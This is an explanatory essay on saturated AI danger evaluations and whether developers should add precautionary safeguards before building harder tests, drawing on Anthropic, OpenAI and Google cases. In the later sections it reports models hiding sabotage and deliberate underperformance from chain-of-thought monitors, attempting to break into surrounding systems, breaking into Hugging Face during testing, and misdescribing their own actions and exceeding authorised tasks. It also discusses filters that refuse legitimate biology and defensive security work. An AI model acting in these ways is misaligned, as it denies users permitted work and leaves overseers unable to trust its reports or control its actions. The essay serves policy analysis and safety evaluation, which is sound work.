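# Building harder tests before acting on saturated AI danger evaluations: incentives and delays

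## What a saturated danger test shows and what decision follows

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer systems or speeding up AI research itself. Developers run them before releasing a model and often during training. They use the results to apply company policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft or misbehaviour of a model, including output filters, monitoring, access limits and security for its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the other safeguards.

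Most of the argument over these tests concerns three companies and one outside evaluator. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR is a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities and has piloted risk assessments with all three companies.

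### If a model can do X, then we add Y

METR introduced the idea behind frontier AI safety policies in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published one by the end of 2025, and nine of those policies contained capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the approach, calls such promises if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development if they are not ready. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example in which X is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Y requires that even a determined user reliably fail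 to get that advice out of the deployed model, and that terrorists be highly unlikely to get hold of the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even store it.

The companies' own thresholds look similar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model that reaches it must move from AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), one of Anthropic's numbered sets of safeguards, to the stricter ASL-3. OpenAI has two thresholds for each kind of risk. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines a "High" capability as one that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" capability as one that could open unprecedented routes. OpenAI's *Preparedness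 Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for both, and also during development for Critical capabilities. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels.

Karnofsky presents this as a compromise. People who think dangerous models are imminent can expect important safeguards soon, while people who think they are decades off can expect little burden beyond some testing. The compromise depends on someone being able to tell whether the "if" condition has been met.

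### The argument from inability

For several years developers hardly had to face that question, because their models did badly on the tests. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers relied primarily on inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe to release, even unrestrained, because it cannot do the dangerous thing. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) still uses this argument. It treats a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels as an acceptable risk, because the model should lack the abilities needed to cause severe harm.

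*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out steps for arguing that a model cannot cause a catastrophe. Testers first list the ways in which users, or the model itself, could cause one. Since nobody can safely ask a model to help build a real weapon, the testers design proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not do the real thing either. One example is scoring above 50% on a set of questions about bioweapon development. The testers must then show that the model fails even after they train it on the proxy task, because ordinary prompting may not bring out all its abilities. They must also argue that it will still fail after outsiders improve it with better software and tools, which usually means showing a wide margin between what it can do and what would be dangerous.

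When all of that holds, the developer has good evidence that the model is below the danger threshold. But a high score doesn't show that the model is above it, because proxy tasks are usually easier than the thing people fear. Karnofsky arranges the possible tests on a scale. At one end is an experiment nobody would run, in which novices try to make and release a weapon with the model's help while a control group tries without it. Next to it are uplift trials, which compare how well people do a risky task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with and without AI help. At the other end are the cheapest tests, written questions about chemistry and biology, which were the most common kind in 2024. A model that cannot answer these questions will be a poor adviser to someone planning an attack, but a model that answers them all may be a poor adviser too, just as a student with top marks in the written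 exam may be useless in the lab.

Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, thought that developers could easily show a dangerous ability by having the model perform an array of proxy tasks, and that showing its absence would be the hard part. That is right when the proxies closely resemble the real task, but the proxies that are easy to run do not resemble it closely.

### When nearly every model passes

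The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines saturation in the usual way: many models score near the top of a test, so it no longer separates them well. For a danger test, the distinction that matters is between a safe level of ability and a dangerous one. A test can stop making that distinction while some models still score higher than others.

Tests saturate often and fast. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the weaknesses of AI testing, cites a study that found high or very high saturation in twenty-nine of sixty widely used benchmarks. Those were mostly general tests, but danger tests have saturated too. Transformer's early 2025 article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes Lab-Bench, a set of biology tests released in July 2024. By September an OpenAI model scored 75% on its questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared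 with about 79% for human experts with internet access. In the same article, Buck Shlegeris, who designs evaluations at the non-profit Redwood Research, predicted that inability arguments, which hold that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities, would fail within the year.

Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. The results are not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". A plainer name is "grey zone", meaning the range in which a developer can show neither that risk is low nor that it is high.

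A little arithmetic makes it clearer why a pass is so uninformative. The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose that, on everything else a developer knows, a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, in the sense of being above the threshold. Suppose that 95% of dangerous models pass the test, and that 80% of harmless ones pass it too. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 95 of those pass. Of the 900 harmless ones, 720 pass. Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of danger once the result is in, amounts to counting the dangerous models among those with the same result:

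P(dangerous, given a pass) = 95 / (95 + 720) ≈ 11.7%

P(dangerous, given a fail) = 5 / (5 + 180) ≈ 2.7%

A pass raises the estimate only slightly, from 10% to about 12%, while a fail lowers it to under 3%. A fail is still reassuring, but only 185 of the 1,000 models fail, and that number shrinks as models improve. If 95% of harmless models also passed, the estimate would stay at 10% whatever the result.

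If only 10% of harmless models could pass the same test when it was new, 815 of the 1,000 models would have failed, each with about a 0.6% chance of being dangerous. A model that passed would have had a 51% chance of being dangerous. The dangerous models are the same in both cases, but more harmless models now pass, either because they know more biology or because they have memorised similar questions from their training data, which Karnofsky warns can happen.

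The example makes the real situation look better than it is by holding the starting figure at 10%. The knowledge that lets a harmless model pass a biology test is also part of what a dangerous model would need, so each generation may start from a higher figure than the last, and a saturated test doesn't help estimate how much higher.

By a crude calculation, safeguards that would fully prevent the harm are worth adding when the probability of danger times the size of the harm exceeds their cost. With no test, the probability is 10%, so the harm would have to be ten times the cost of the safeguards. After a pass, at 12%, it would have to be about nine times the cost, and after a fail, at 2.7%, about 37 times. A pass therefore changes the decision very little. The larger change is that the developer can no longer get a fail, which used to justify going without safeguards. A developer in the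 grey zone is nearly back where it would be without the test, and has to decide based on its prior estimate of the danger and the cost of the safeguards, both of which are widely disputed.

### What a developer can do next

A company can keep releasing models under its existing safeguards while its researchers build a harder test, on the argument that passing an easy test was never strong evidence of danger. Google's current framework allows for this. Its tests have alert thresholds, set to give warning before a model reaches a critical capability level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level. If it judges that the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, its response may include updating the alert threshold. This is sensible for an early warning, but it relies on the company's own judgement, made just after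 the test has stopped producing reassuring results.

Or the developer can add safeguards while it builds the harder test. These safeguards are precautionary, applied because the developer cannot rule out that the model is over the threshold, even though it has not found that it is. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that this might go on for a substantial period with models that were not demonstrably close to the threshold. The company activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

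Holding the model back is the most burdensome option for the developer. In its first framework, Google DeepMind (2024) said that if a model reached the warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or add protocols such as more precise early-warning tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier two-week pause in some of its training. That pause followed both a security incident and early signs of dangerous ability in an upcoming model, so saturated tests were at most part of the reason.

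The remaining option is for the developer to write a risk report instead of asking whether the model has passed a particular mark. In the report, the developer argues how large the overall risk from its models is, given their abilities and the safeguards around them. Anthropic moved in this direction when it restructured its policy in February 2026. For example, the section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) on misaligned models, those that act against their developer's intentions, makes a series of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that catastrophic harm from known kinds of misalignment is likely to be mitigated. Test results are evidence for such claims, but no single score is decisive.

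These courses overlap. A company can hold a model back for a month and then release it with extra safeguards, and a risk report can lead to either. A company can also add safeguards while it builds a better test. The dispute is over what applies while the old test is saturated and the new one is unfinished.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened safeguards around a model called Astra while building harder tests for it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that in early August the company concluded it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. It immediately tightened security around the model and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, while testing continued. One of the existing tests was no longer much use. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench,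 which asks for working attacks on software flaws that are already public. The Critical threshold concerns undiscovered flaws, and the company also worried that the test material had leaked into the training data. So it built a new version from twenty recently disclosed flaws and had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. On 1 September OpenAI announced that the model met the threshold. By then it had spent several weeks strengthening the safeguards and had delayed parts of the model's development and release.

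That was quick, but cybersecurity is a favourable case for testing. Testers can let a model attack a real browser on an isolated machine without harming anyone, so the hardest test is very nearly the dangerous act. Nobody can do the same with a pathogen, so a developer that waits for a comparable answer in biology has to rely on substitute tests.

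## The case for building harder tests before adding safeguards

The first argument for waiting is that a high score on those substitute tests is weak evidence of danger, and so a poor reason to restrict a product that many people use for ordinary work. On this view, a developer should find out whether the danger is real before adding restrictions.

Different people hold different parts of this view. In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024), Luca Righetti argued that the tests at the time were too easy to justify costly measures, and that developers should start with a test that could justify them and work backwards. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues call for precise accounts of how AI would add to the risk and for well-controlled experiments, and they object to mandating assessments that lack a sound theory or method. In *Anthropic, please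 don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a June 2026 guest post for Cremieux, an anonymous biologist puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that a new technology is unusually dangerous.

None of them defends waiting without interim measures. Righetti mainly wanted developers to start on harder tests before they needed them. The biologist comes closest, but is arguing mostly against government regulation. Under the fairly modest view that remains, a developer delays only expensive new safeguards, and only until a better test is done.

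### What the biology tests leave out

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, make the most detailed case that the tests are weak. Writing for Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, they looked at eight AI companies shortly after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Four of them (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no biological test results. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

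The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, one of the three most common sets, asks multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Ho and Berg think many of these read like a science quiz, and they suspect this is because its designers wanted it mainly for research on making models "unlearn" such knowledge. LAB-Bench, another of the three, is closer to research work, but its designers did not set out to measure dangerous abilities. They made its error-correction questions by inserting mistakes into published laboratory protocols, and an attacker could look up the correct versions.

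Ho and Berg consider the third, the Virology Capabilities Test, much more informative. It comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and measures how well a model can troubleshoot failed virology experiments, which often takes practical knowledge that nobody has written down online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. Anthropic had described the test as saturated because models beat the experts. Ho and Berg think that was probably a mistake, since 43.8% is far from full marks. That leaves plenty of room for ranking models, but once a model has beaten the experts, it is unclear what a higher score would show about danger.

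The other tests are harder to judge because the companies publish so little about them. In Anthropic's uplift trial on planning how to acquire a bioweapon, people with only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic set one level of concern at five times that score, or 125%, which no one could reach unless the scale runs past 100%. It published neither the scale's range nor the marking scheme. Companies also use red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help from a model, but OpenAI did not specify in its report on o3 and o4-mini whether its biological red-teamers were experts.

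The tests take place almost entirely in text. A person making a pathogen also needs a laboratory, materials and hands-on skill, and has to keep going when experiments fail. Ho and Berg accept that the tests barely measure these obstacles, but are unsure how large they are. Virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other difficulties, and many people already have access to a laboratory. Righetti said it can take months to learn to use a pipette, but one reader replied that they had learned in high school.

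Ho and Berg conclude that existing tests do not provide strong evidence that models can enable amateurs to develop bioweapons, but that Anthropic was still "largely justified" in activating its ASL-3 safeguards. Both can be true because Opus 4 was in the grey zone. Doubts about the tests' validity are a reason to build a better test, but they don't show that it is safe to go without safeguards in the meantime. About a year later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and its assessments indicated that the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Fable 5 is a much stronger model, so that finding doesn't settle whether Opus 4 was dangerous.

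### What safeguards cost

Of the safeguards, filters have the best figures for computing costs and refusals of harmless requests. Anthropic's filters, called "constitutional classifiers", are AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safety training from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. A later version added about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

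Those averages hide how unevenly safeguards can affect users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a weaker model. The company said at launch that such fallbacks, justified or not, occurred in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. A small outside probe, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, tried 120 ordinary exam questions. The filter blocked 43, including all fifteen in high-school biology, one of which was about natural selection in giraffes. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, and an older Claude model answered all 120. An update in August cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that professional biologists and drug developers still could not use the model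 for their work.

Other companies' filters make similar mistakes. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen combinations of model and software on 61 legitimate tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that concealed a hazard. The systems refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones, and nearly all of them refused a larger share of the legitimate tasks. This is partly due to the test's design, because the legitimate tasks were full of words like "pathogen", while the hazards were in attached data, such as the sequence of a toxic protein. But real attackers would also avoid the obvious words.

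In cybersecurity, safeguards may turn away defenders. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 requests from student teams defending networks in a competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of requests overall and 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure. They refused students who said they had permission more often than students who did not say so (21.8% against 11.6%).

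Safeguards also take time and staff. OpenAI warns users that extra checks on some biology and cybersecurity requests can cause delays. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before the model's launch, the company moved people from various teams to double the number working on safeguards. It doesn't name the teams, so other safety work plausibly lost staff, but the loss is unmeasured.

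Broad safeguard filters also hinder outside testing. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on one set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's score fell from 93% to 56% when its safeguards intervened. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes a protein-design test on which three of six leading models refused every task. A developer can switch off its own filters for testing, but outsiders usually can't, so adding safeguards first may delay independent versions of the harder test.

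The best reply is that much of this burden comes from crude filters, which developers can refine. *BioTIER* (2026) compared 52 models and concluded that a model can refuse more dangerous biology questions without refusing more harmless ones. Weidener and colleagues found that nineteen models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of the same biology research prompts. The model that best separated risky requests from harmless ones ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Anthropic also defends its crude filter as the less disruptive choice, because holding Fable 5 back until the filter was more precise would have delayed access for everyone by weeks or months.

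How much evidence a developer needs depends on the safeguard. Righetti was thinking of locking down weights and pausing development, which are far more burdensome than a filter that adds 1% to computing costs and wrongly refuses one question in 2,000. The burden of a safeguard is therefore a strong argument against a pause, a fairly strong one against blocking nearly all of biology for months, and a weak one against a narrow filter.

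### Who has to be convinced

Righetti's main worry was that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every danger test then available, while many decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to act on. If the models really were dangerous, nobody would have a test ready to convince those decision-makers. He also cites a principle from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

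The point also applies to rival companies, because a determined user whose dangerous request is blocked by one developer can switch to another that answers it. Refusal rates vary widely, which suggests that users have plenty of choice. Wintermute and colleagues interpret the variation in their own results as a sign that developers haven't agreed on how much research value to give up for safety. A test result that everyone accepted would make it easier for them to agree.

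But governments sometimes act on much less evidence. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart Mythos 5, the US government placed export controls on both. It had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software flaws. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic then found in its own tests that several weaker models could identify the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter that also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

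So governments can act without a convincing test. The episode still gives Righetti some support, because on Anthropic's account thin evidence led to a blunt measure that cut off every user over a technique that exposed no unusual ability. Anthropic has since started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for judging how serious such a bypass is.

### Harder tests for biology and hacking

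Righetti sketched a "gold standard" test for biology. Non-experts would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would get $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory resembling a garage set-up, and would have to find the protocol, buy the equipment and learn the techniques alone. For safety, organisers could choose a defective virus and leave the most sensitive steps to a trusted team working with law enforcement.

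This would cover much of what written tests omit. Researchers have since put novices in a real laboratory with and without AI help, but Ho and Berg doubt that even such trials can settle the question. A trial may overstate the danger if the task is too simple or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and may understate it if participants have less time and determination than a real attacker.

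Most of the other biology tests are cheaper and compare models with experts. On BioLP-bench, a harder test of laboratory protocols, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34% against an expert average of 38%, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. SecureBio builds each test around one capability and combines the tests into a suite, as its researcher Bryce Cai explains in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. A suite can show which steps a model handles well, but deciding whether a novice could complete them all in sequence still takes judgement.

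Testers of AI hacking skills have moved from isolated puzzles towards whole attacks. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* describes a benchmark that the testing company Irregular released in June 2026. It measures whether a model can run its own code on a remote machine, gain higher privileges there and reach a restricted network. The security company Wiz and the evaluation company Vals AI have been developing similar tests. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that his company's AI agents had surpassed every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He wants the next tests to use environments that resemble production systems, involve longer attacks and record how much effort each attack takes.

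Realistic tests are expensive and sometimes dangerous. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, describes a request to build a "hard mode" test using serious, unpublished software flaws. His team would have to buy information about them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A model that can attack a realistic test network may also attack real systems. During a safety test, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A developer that postpones safeguards until after the harder test therefore still needs some, such as isolation and monitoring, to run the test.

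The most serious objection to putting tests first is that people can demand better evidence after every result. This happens in Righetti's own essay, which moves from quizzes to questions that a web search cannot answer, then to troubleshooting, and then to mentoring novices in a laboratory. After each step, he finds that a reasonable sceptic could still say "maybe". AI Frontiers warns that companies have begun to set the threshold for concern so high that real virologists, who have the skills to do serious harm, might not meet it.

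Righetti proposes agreeing in advance on tests hard and realistic enough that passing them would clearly justify action. That would stop a developer from raising new objections after seeing the score. The tests would need a pass mark, however, and Righetti leaves open whether a 5% success rate among the novices would be alarming enough, or whether it should take 50%. One of his readers asked what would follow if most people in both groups succeeded. The test would then have revealed a serious danger, but safeguards on AI models would do little to reduce it.

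## The case for adding safeguards as soon as danger cannot be ruled out

While researchers argue over the pass mark for a better test, the model that saturated the old one has to run under some set of safeguards. On the precautionary view, it should be the stricter set. A developer that wants to treat a model as harmless has to show that it is below the capability threshold. Once the old test can no longer show this, the stricter safeguards apply until a better test does, even if nobody has proved that the model is dangerous. This reverses the burden of proof that the anonymous biologist wanted to place on whoever calls a technology unusually dangerous.

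When Anthropic first acted on this rule, in May 2025, it said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that the model had not passed the threshold.

The main reason for the rule is that an unnecessary safeguard is often easier to undo than the harm from a missing one. A filter on a harmless model frustrates some biologists and uses some computing power, but the developer can switch it off as soon as a better test clears the model. If the developer leaves a dangerous model unprotected, it may not be able to repair the damage, because it cannot recall weights that a thief has copied, instructions that a user has saved, or a pathogen that someone has released. The argument is weaker for safeguards that are themselves hard to undo. If a company pauses a training run for two months, neither the company nor the people who would have used the model can recover that time.

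The developer usually pays for the harder test and decides how many people work on it. Adding safeguards before the test is finished gives a developer that finds them burdensome a reason to hurry, whereas waiting for the result lets the developer save money by working slowly. Early safeguards also create a bad incentive, since the quickest way to clear a model is to write a test so hard that no model could pass it.

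Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives a more practical reason. The company expected its first attempt at strict safeguards to have flaws, and wanted to find them before it had a model that clearly needed the safeguards. It also noted that the closer a model gets to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

### Claude Opus 4

In early 2025 Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 safeguards. But the model had improved at some tasks related to biological weapons, so the company decided to give its next and most advanced model, Claude Opus 4, stronger protections even if nobody had yet shown that it needed them. Opus 4's test results were mixed.

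The most direct evidence was the uplift trial on acquiring a bioweapon, described in Anthropic's system card, or published test report, for its Claude 4 models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan. One group had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25%, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%.

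Anthropic's threat analysis had treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times as an acceptable risk. Opus 4 was below that limit, but the company decided it was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was reasonable for such a small trial. Anthropic gives both averages as plus or minus 13 points, and if the true figures were 20% and 68%, the uplift would be 3.4 times. On the other hand, every participant made critical errors, with or without Claude.

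The table compares Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time. In the virology tasks, each model worked on its own to design a workflow and laboratory protocols for obtaining a virus, with five attempts allowed.

| Test | Mark for ruling out ASL-3 | Mark for concern | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial | 2.8 times or less | 5 times or more | 1.70 times | 2.53 times |
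| Virology task 1 | below 50% | above 80% | 55% | 83% |
| Virology task 2 | below 50% | above 80% | 63.5% | 72% |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | none published | 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |

Opus 4 scored above the threshold for concern on one virology task, although it did slightly worse than its predecessor on the weapons questions. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model for three days and found substantially increased risk in certain parts of the route to a weapon. They also found errors by the model that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

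Sonnet 4 is the harder case for the principle. It scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's scheme called for further evaluation. Anthropic still concluded that the model did not need ASL-3 safeguards. It had other evidence, including the lower uplift and Deloitte's view that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7, but the uplift trial had used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4. A stricter reading of "ruled out" would have put both models under ASL-3.

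Anthropic did rule out the next level, ASL-4, for Opus 4. ASL-4 covers substantial help to state weapons programmes in biology and the ability to replace an entry-level researcher in AI research. The biological evidence was fairly thin. One expert questioned the model for two days and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. All the models scored clearly below the threshold on four of six computational biology tasks. A set of questions on creative biology had no agreed threshold, and Anthropic described its work on the threats at this level as preliminary. The company therefore took precautions at ASL-3 but still relied on an argument that the model lacked the dangerous capabilities at ASL-4.

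The safeguards Anthropic switched on were narrow. Its filters at first covered only biological weapons. Slower systems looked for misuse afterwards, outside researchers could earn rewards for finding ways round the filters, and vetted users could get exemptions. Anthropic also protected the model's weights with more than a hundred security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. One control limited how fast data could leave the company's systems. Because the weights are so large, this would make them slow to steal.

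In May 2025 Anthropic was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards, and said it might return to ASL-2. By February 2026 it reported that it had been improving the safeguards since then, and that a long laboratory trial it had supported had given ambiguous results.

A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that is treated as if it had, and whether the distinction meant that Anthropic had technically kept an earlier promise. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but the distinction matters for any promise that takes effect only when a model has crossed a threshold, because a company that adds safeguards as a precaution never has to say that the model has crossed it.

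### OpenAI from ChatGPT Agent to Astra

OpenAI did something similar. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, it set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing. In July it launched ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated the agent as High in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. It did the same for cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026.

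OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published fourteen months after ChatGPT Agent's launch, still classes the company's newest model as High in biology as a precaution. Astra passed OpenAI's thresholds on three of four tests, but the company thinks two of those may be saturated and is considering retiring them. On one of them, which tests practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63% of questions correctly, below the threshold of 80%. It passed only because OpenAI counts every refusal as a correct answer, which raises the score to 90%. This scoring is sensible when safety training may be masking a model's knowledge, but it also makes it harder to rule out danger. OpenAI notes that laboratory uplift studies could still change its conclusion.

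OpenAI took under four weeks, from 7 August to 1 September 2026, to settle whether Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. When the delay began, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official as saying that the company had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

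In the expert tests on a browser and an operating system, Astra worked from source code and standard tools. The experts supervised for safety but offered no ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It took full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

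The outside results were less clear. Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges of its hardest kind, which use real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the top category. One browser and one operating system also don't obviously count as "many" systems. OpenAI chose the higher classification even though it could have argued for the lower one.

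The precaution took considerable computing power and time while it lasted. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. In mid-August a significant number of Astra training and testing jobs were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure systems, giving priority to safety work. A large training run for future versions restarted only on 28 August. Some of this delay came from the Hugging Face break-in rather than from the unresolved test result.

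OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, two days after announcing that it met the Critical threshold. The case for release no longer depended on what the model could not do. It depended on safeguards and on how the model behaved:

- OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of attempts to get hacking help past the model's safety training, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
- Most users could not get at its strongest abilities. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that asked for a working demonstration of an attack, compared with 92% for approved defenders.
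- In a simulated hacking test with a tempting way to cheat, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems 56% of the time. Astra never did.
- Four private testing companies found no way round the safeguards that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious bypass.

Monitoring was the weakest part of the case. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder than its predecessor to monitor through its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before acting. When testers told it to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes hide sabotage from them. OpenAI found these abilities mostly by instructing the model to show them, and it considers Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety rules on its own initiative. Six days after release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that finding no failures in its tests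 does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

At the end of September OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model misdescribed its own actions more often than its predecessor and went beyond the tasks that users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI held this model back because it had measured a fault, whereas in August it had acted on the earlier Astra model because it did not know whether that model was dangerous. The company still expected to train further models from the same base, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

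### Google and Gemini 4

Google reached the same position on three thresholds with Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews the major AI companies' safety documents, quotes Google's findings on the blog thezvi. The company could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, was approaching the first critical levels for cyberattacks and biological information. It also could not rule out a third level, for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's ability to undermine or evade human oversight.

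Google's wording is more cautious than OpenAI's, because a model can approach a threshold without reaching it. The company released Argon with input and output filters, monitors for its reasoning and actions, and a team to respond to alarms. It also made what it called holistic assessments of the risk of losing control of its models and of how far it had automated its own AI research. Mowshowitz wanted much more detail about the safeguards, which Google keeps vague to protect trade secrets.

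His broader criticism is that all three companies increasingly run a range of tests and then decide how the results look overall. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture that follows the spirit of its rules, but fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. He has found the companies' practical decisions reasonable so far, but objects that "no one is willing to commit to anything". At OpenAI, for instance, an internal advisory group advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, but leadership can reject its recommendation. The precautionary rule is supposed to limit that discretion, but someone still has to decide when the doubt is serious enough to trigger the rule and which safeguards are enough.

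### When the next safeguard is to stop

In each of these cases, the developer could continue its work. Anthropic found that it could implement ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost. OpenAI lost some weeks and a good deal of computing power, then released its model. These cases are good evidence that companies will take precautions when the burden is manageable.

It is much weaker evidence about precautions that developers cannot take. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the safeguards it had outlined for higher levels might be impossible without collective action. Its example was SL5, a security standard from the research organisation RAND that aims to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considers that standard "currently not possible" and thinks it will probably require help from national security agencies. A developer that had promised SL5 and could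 not rule out that its model needed it would have to stop.

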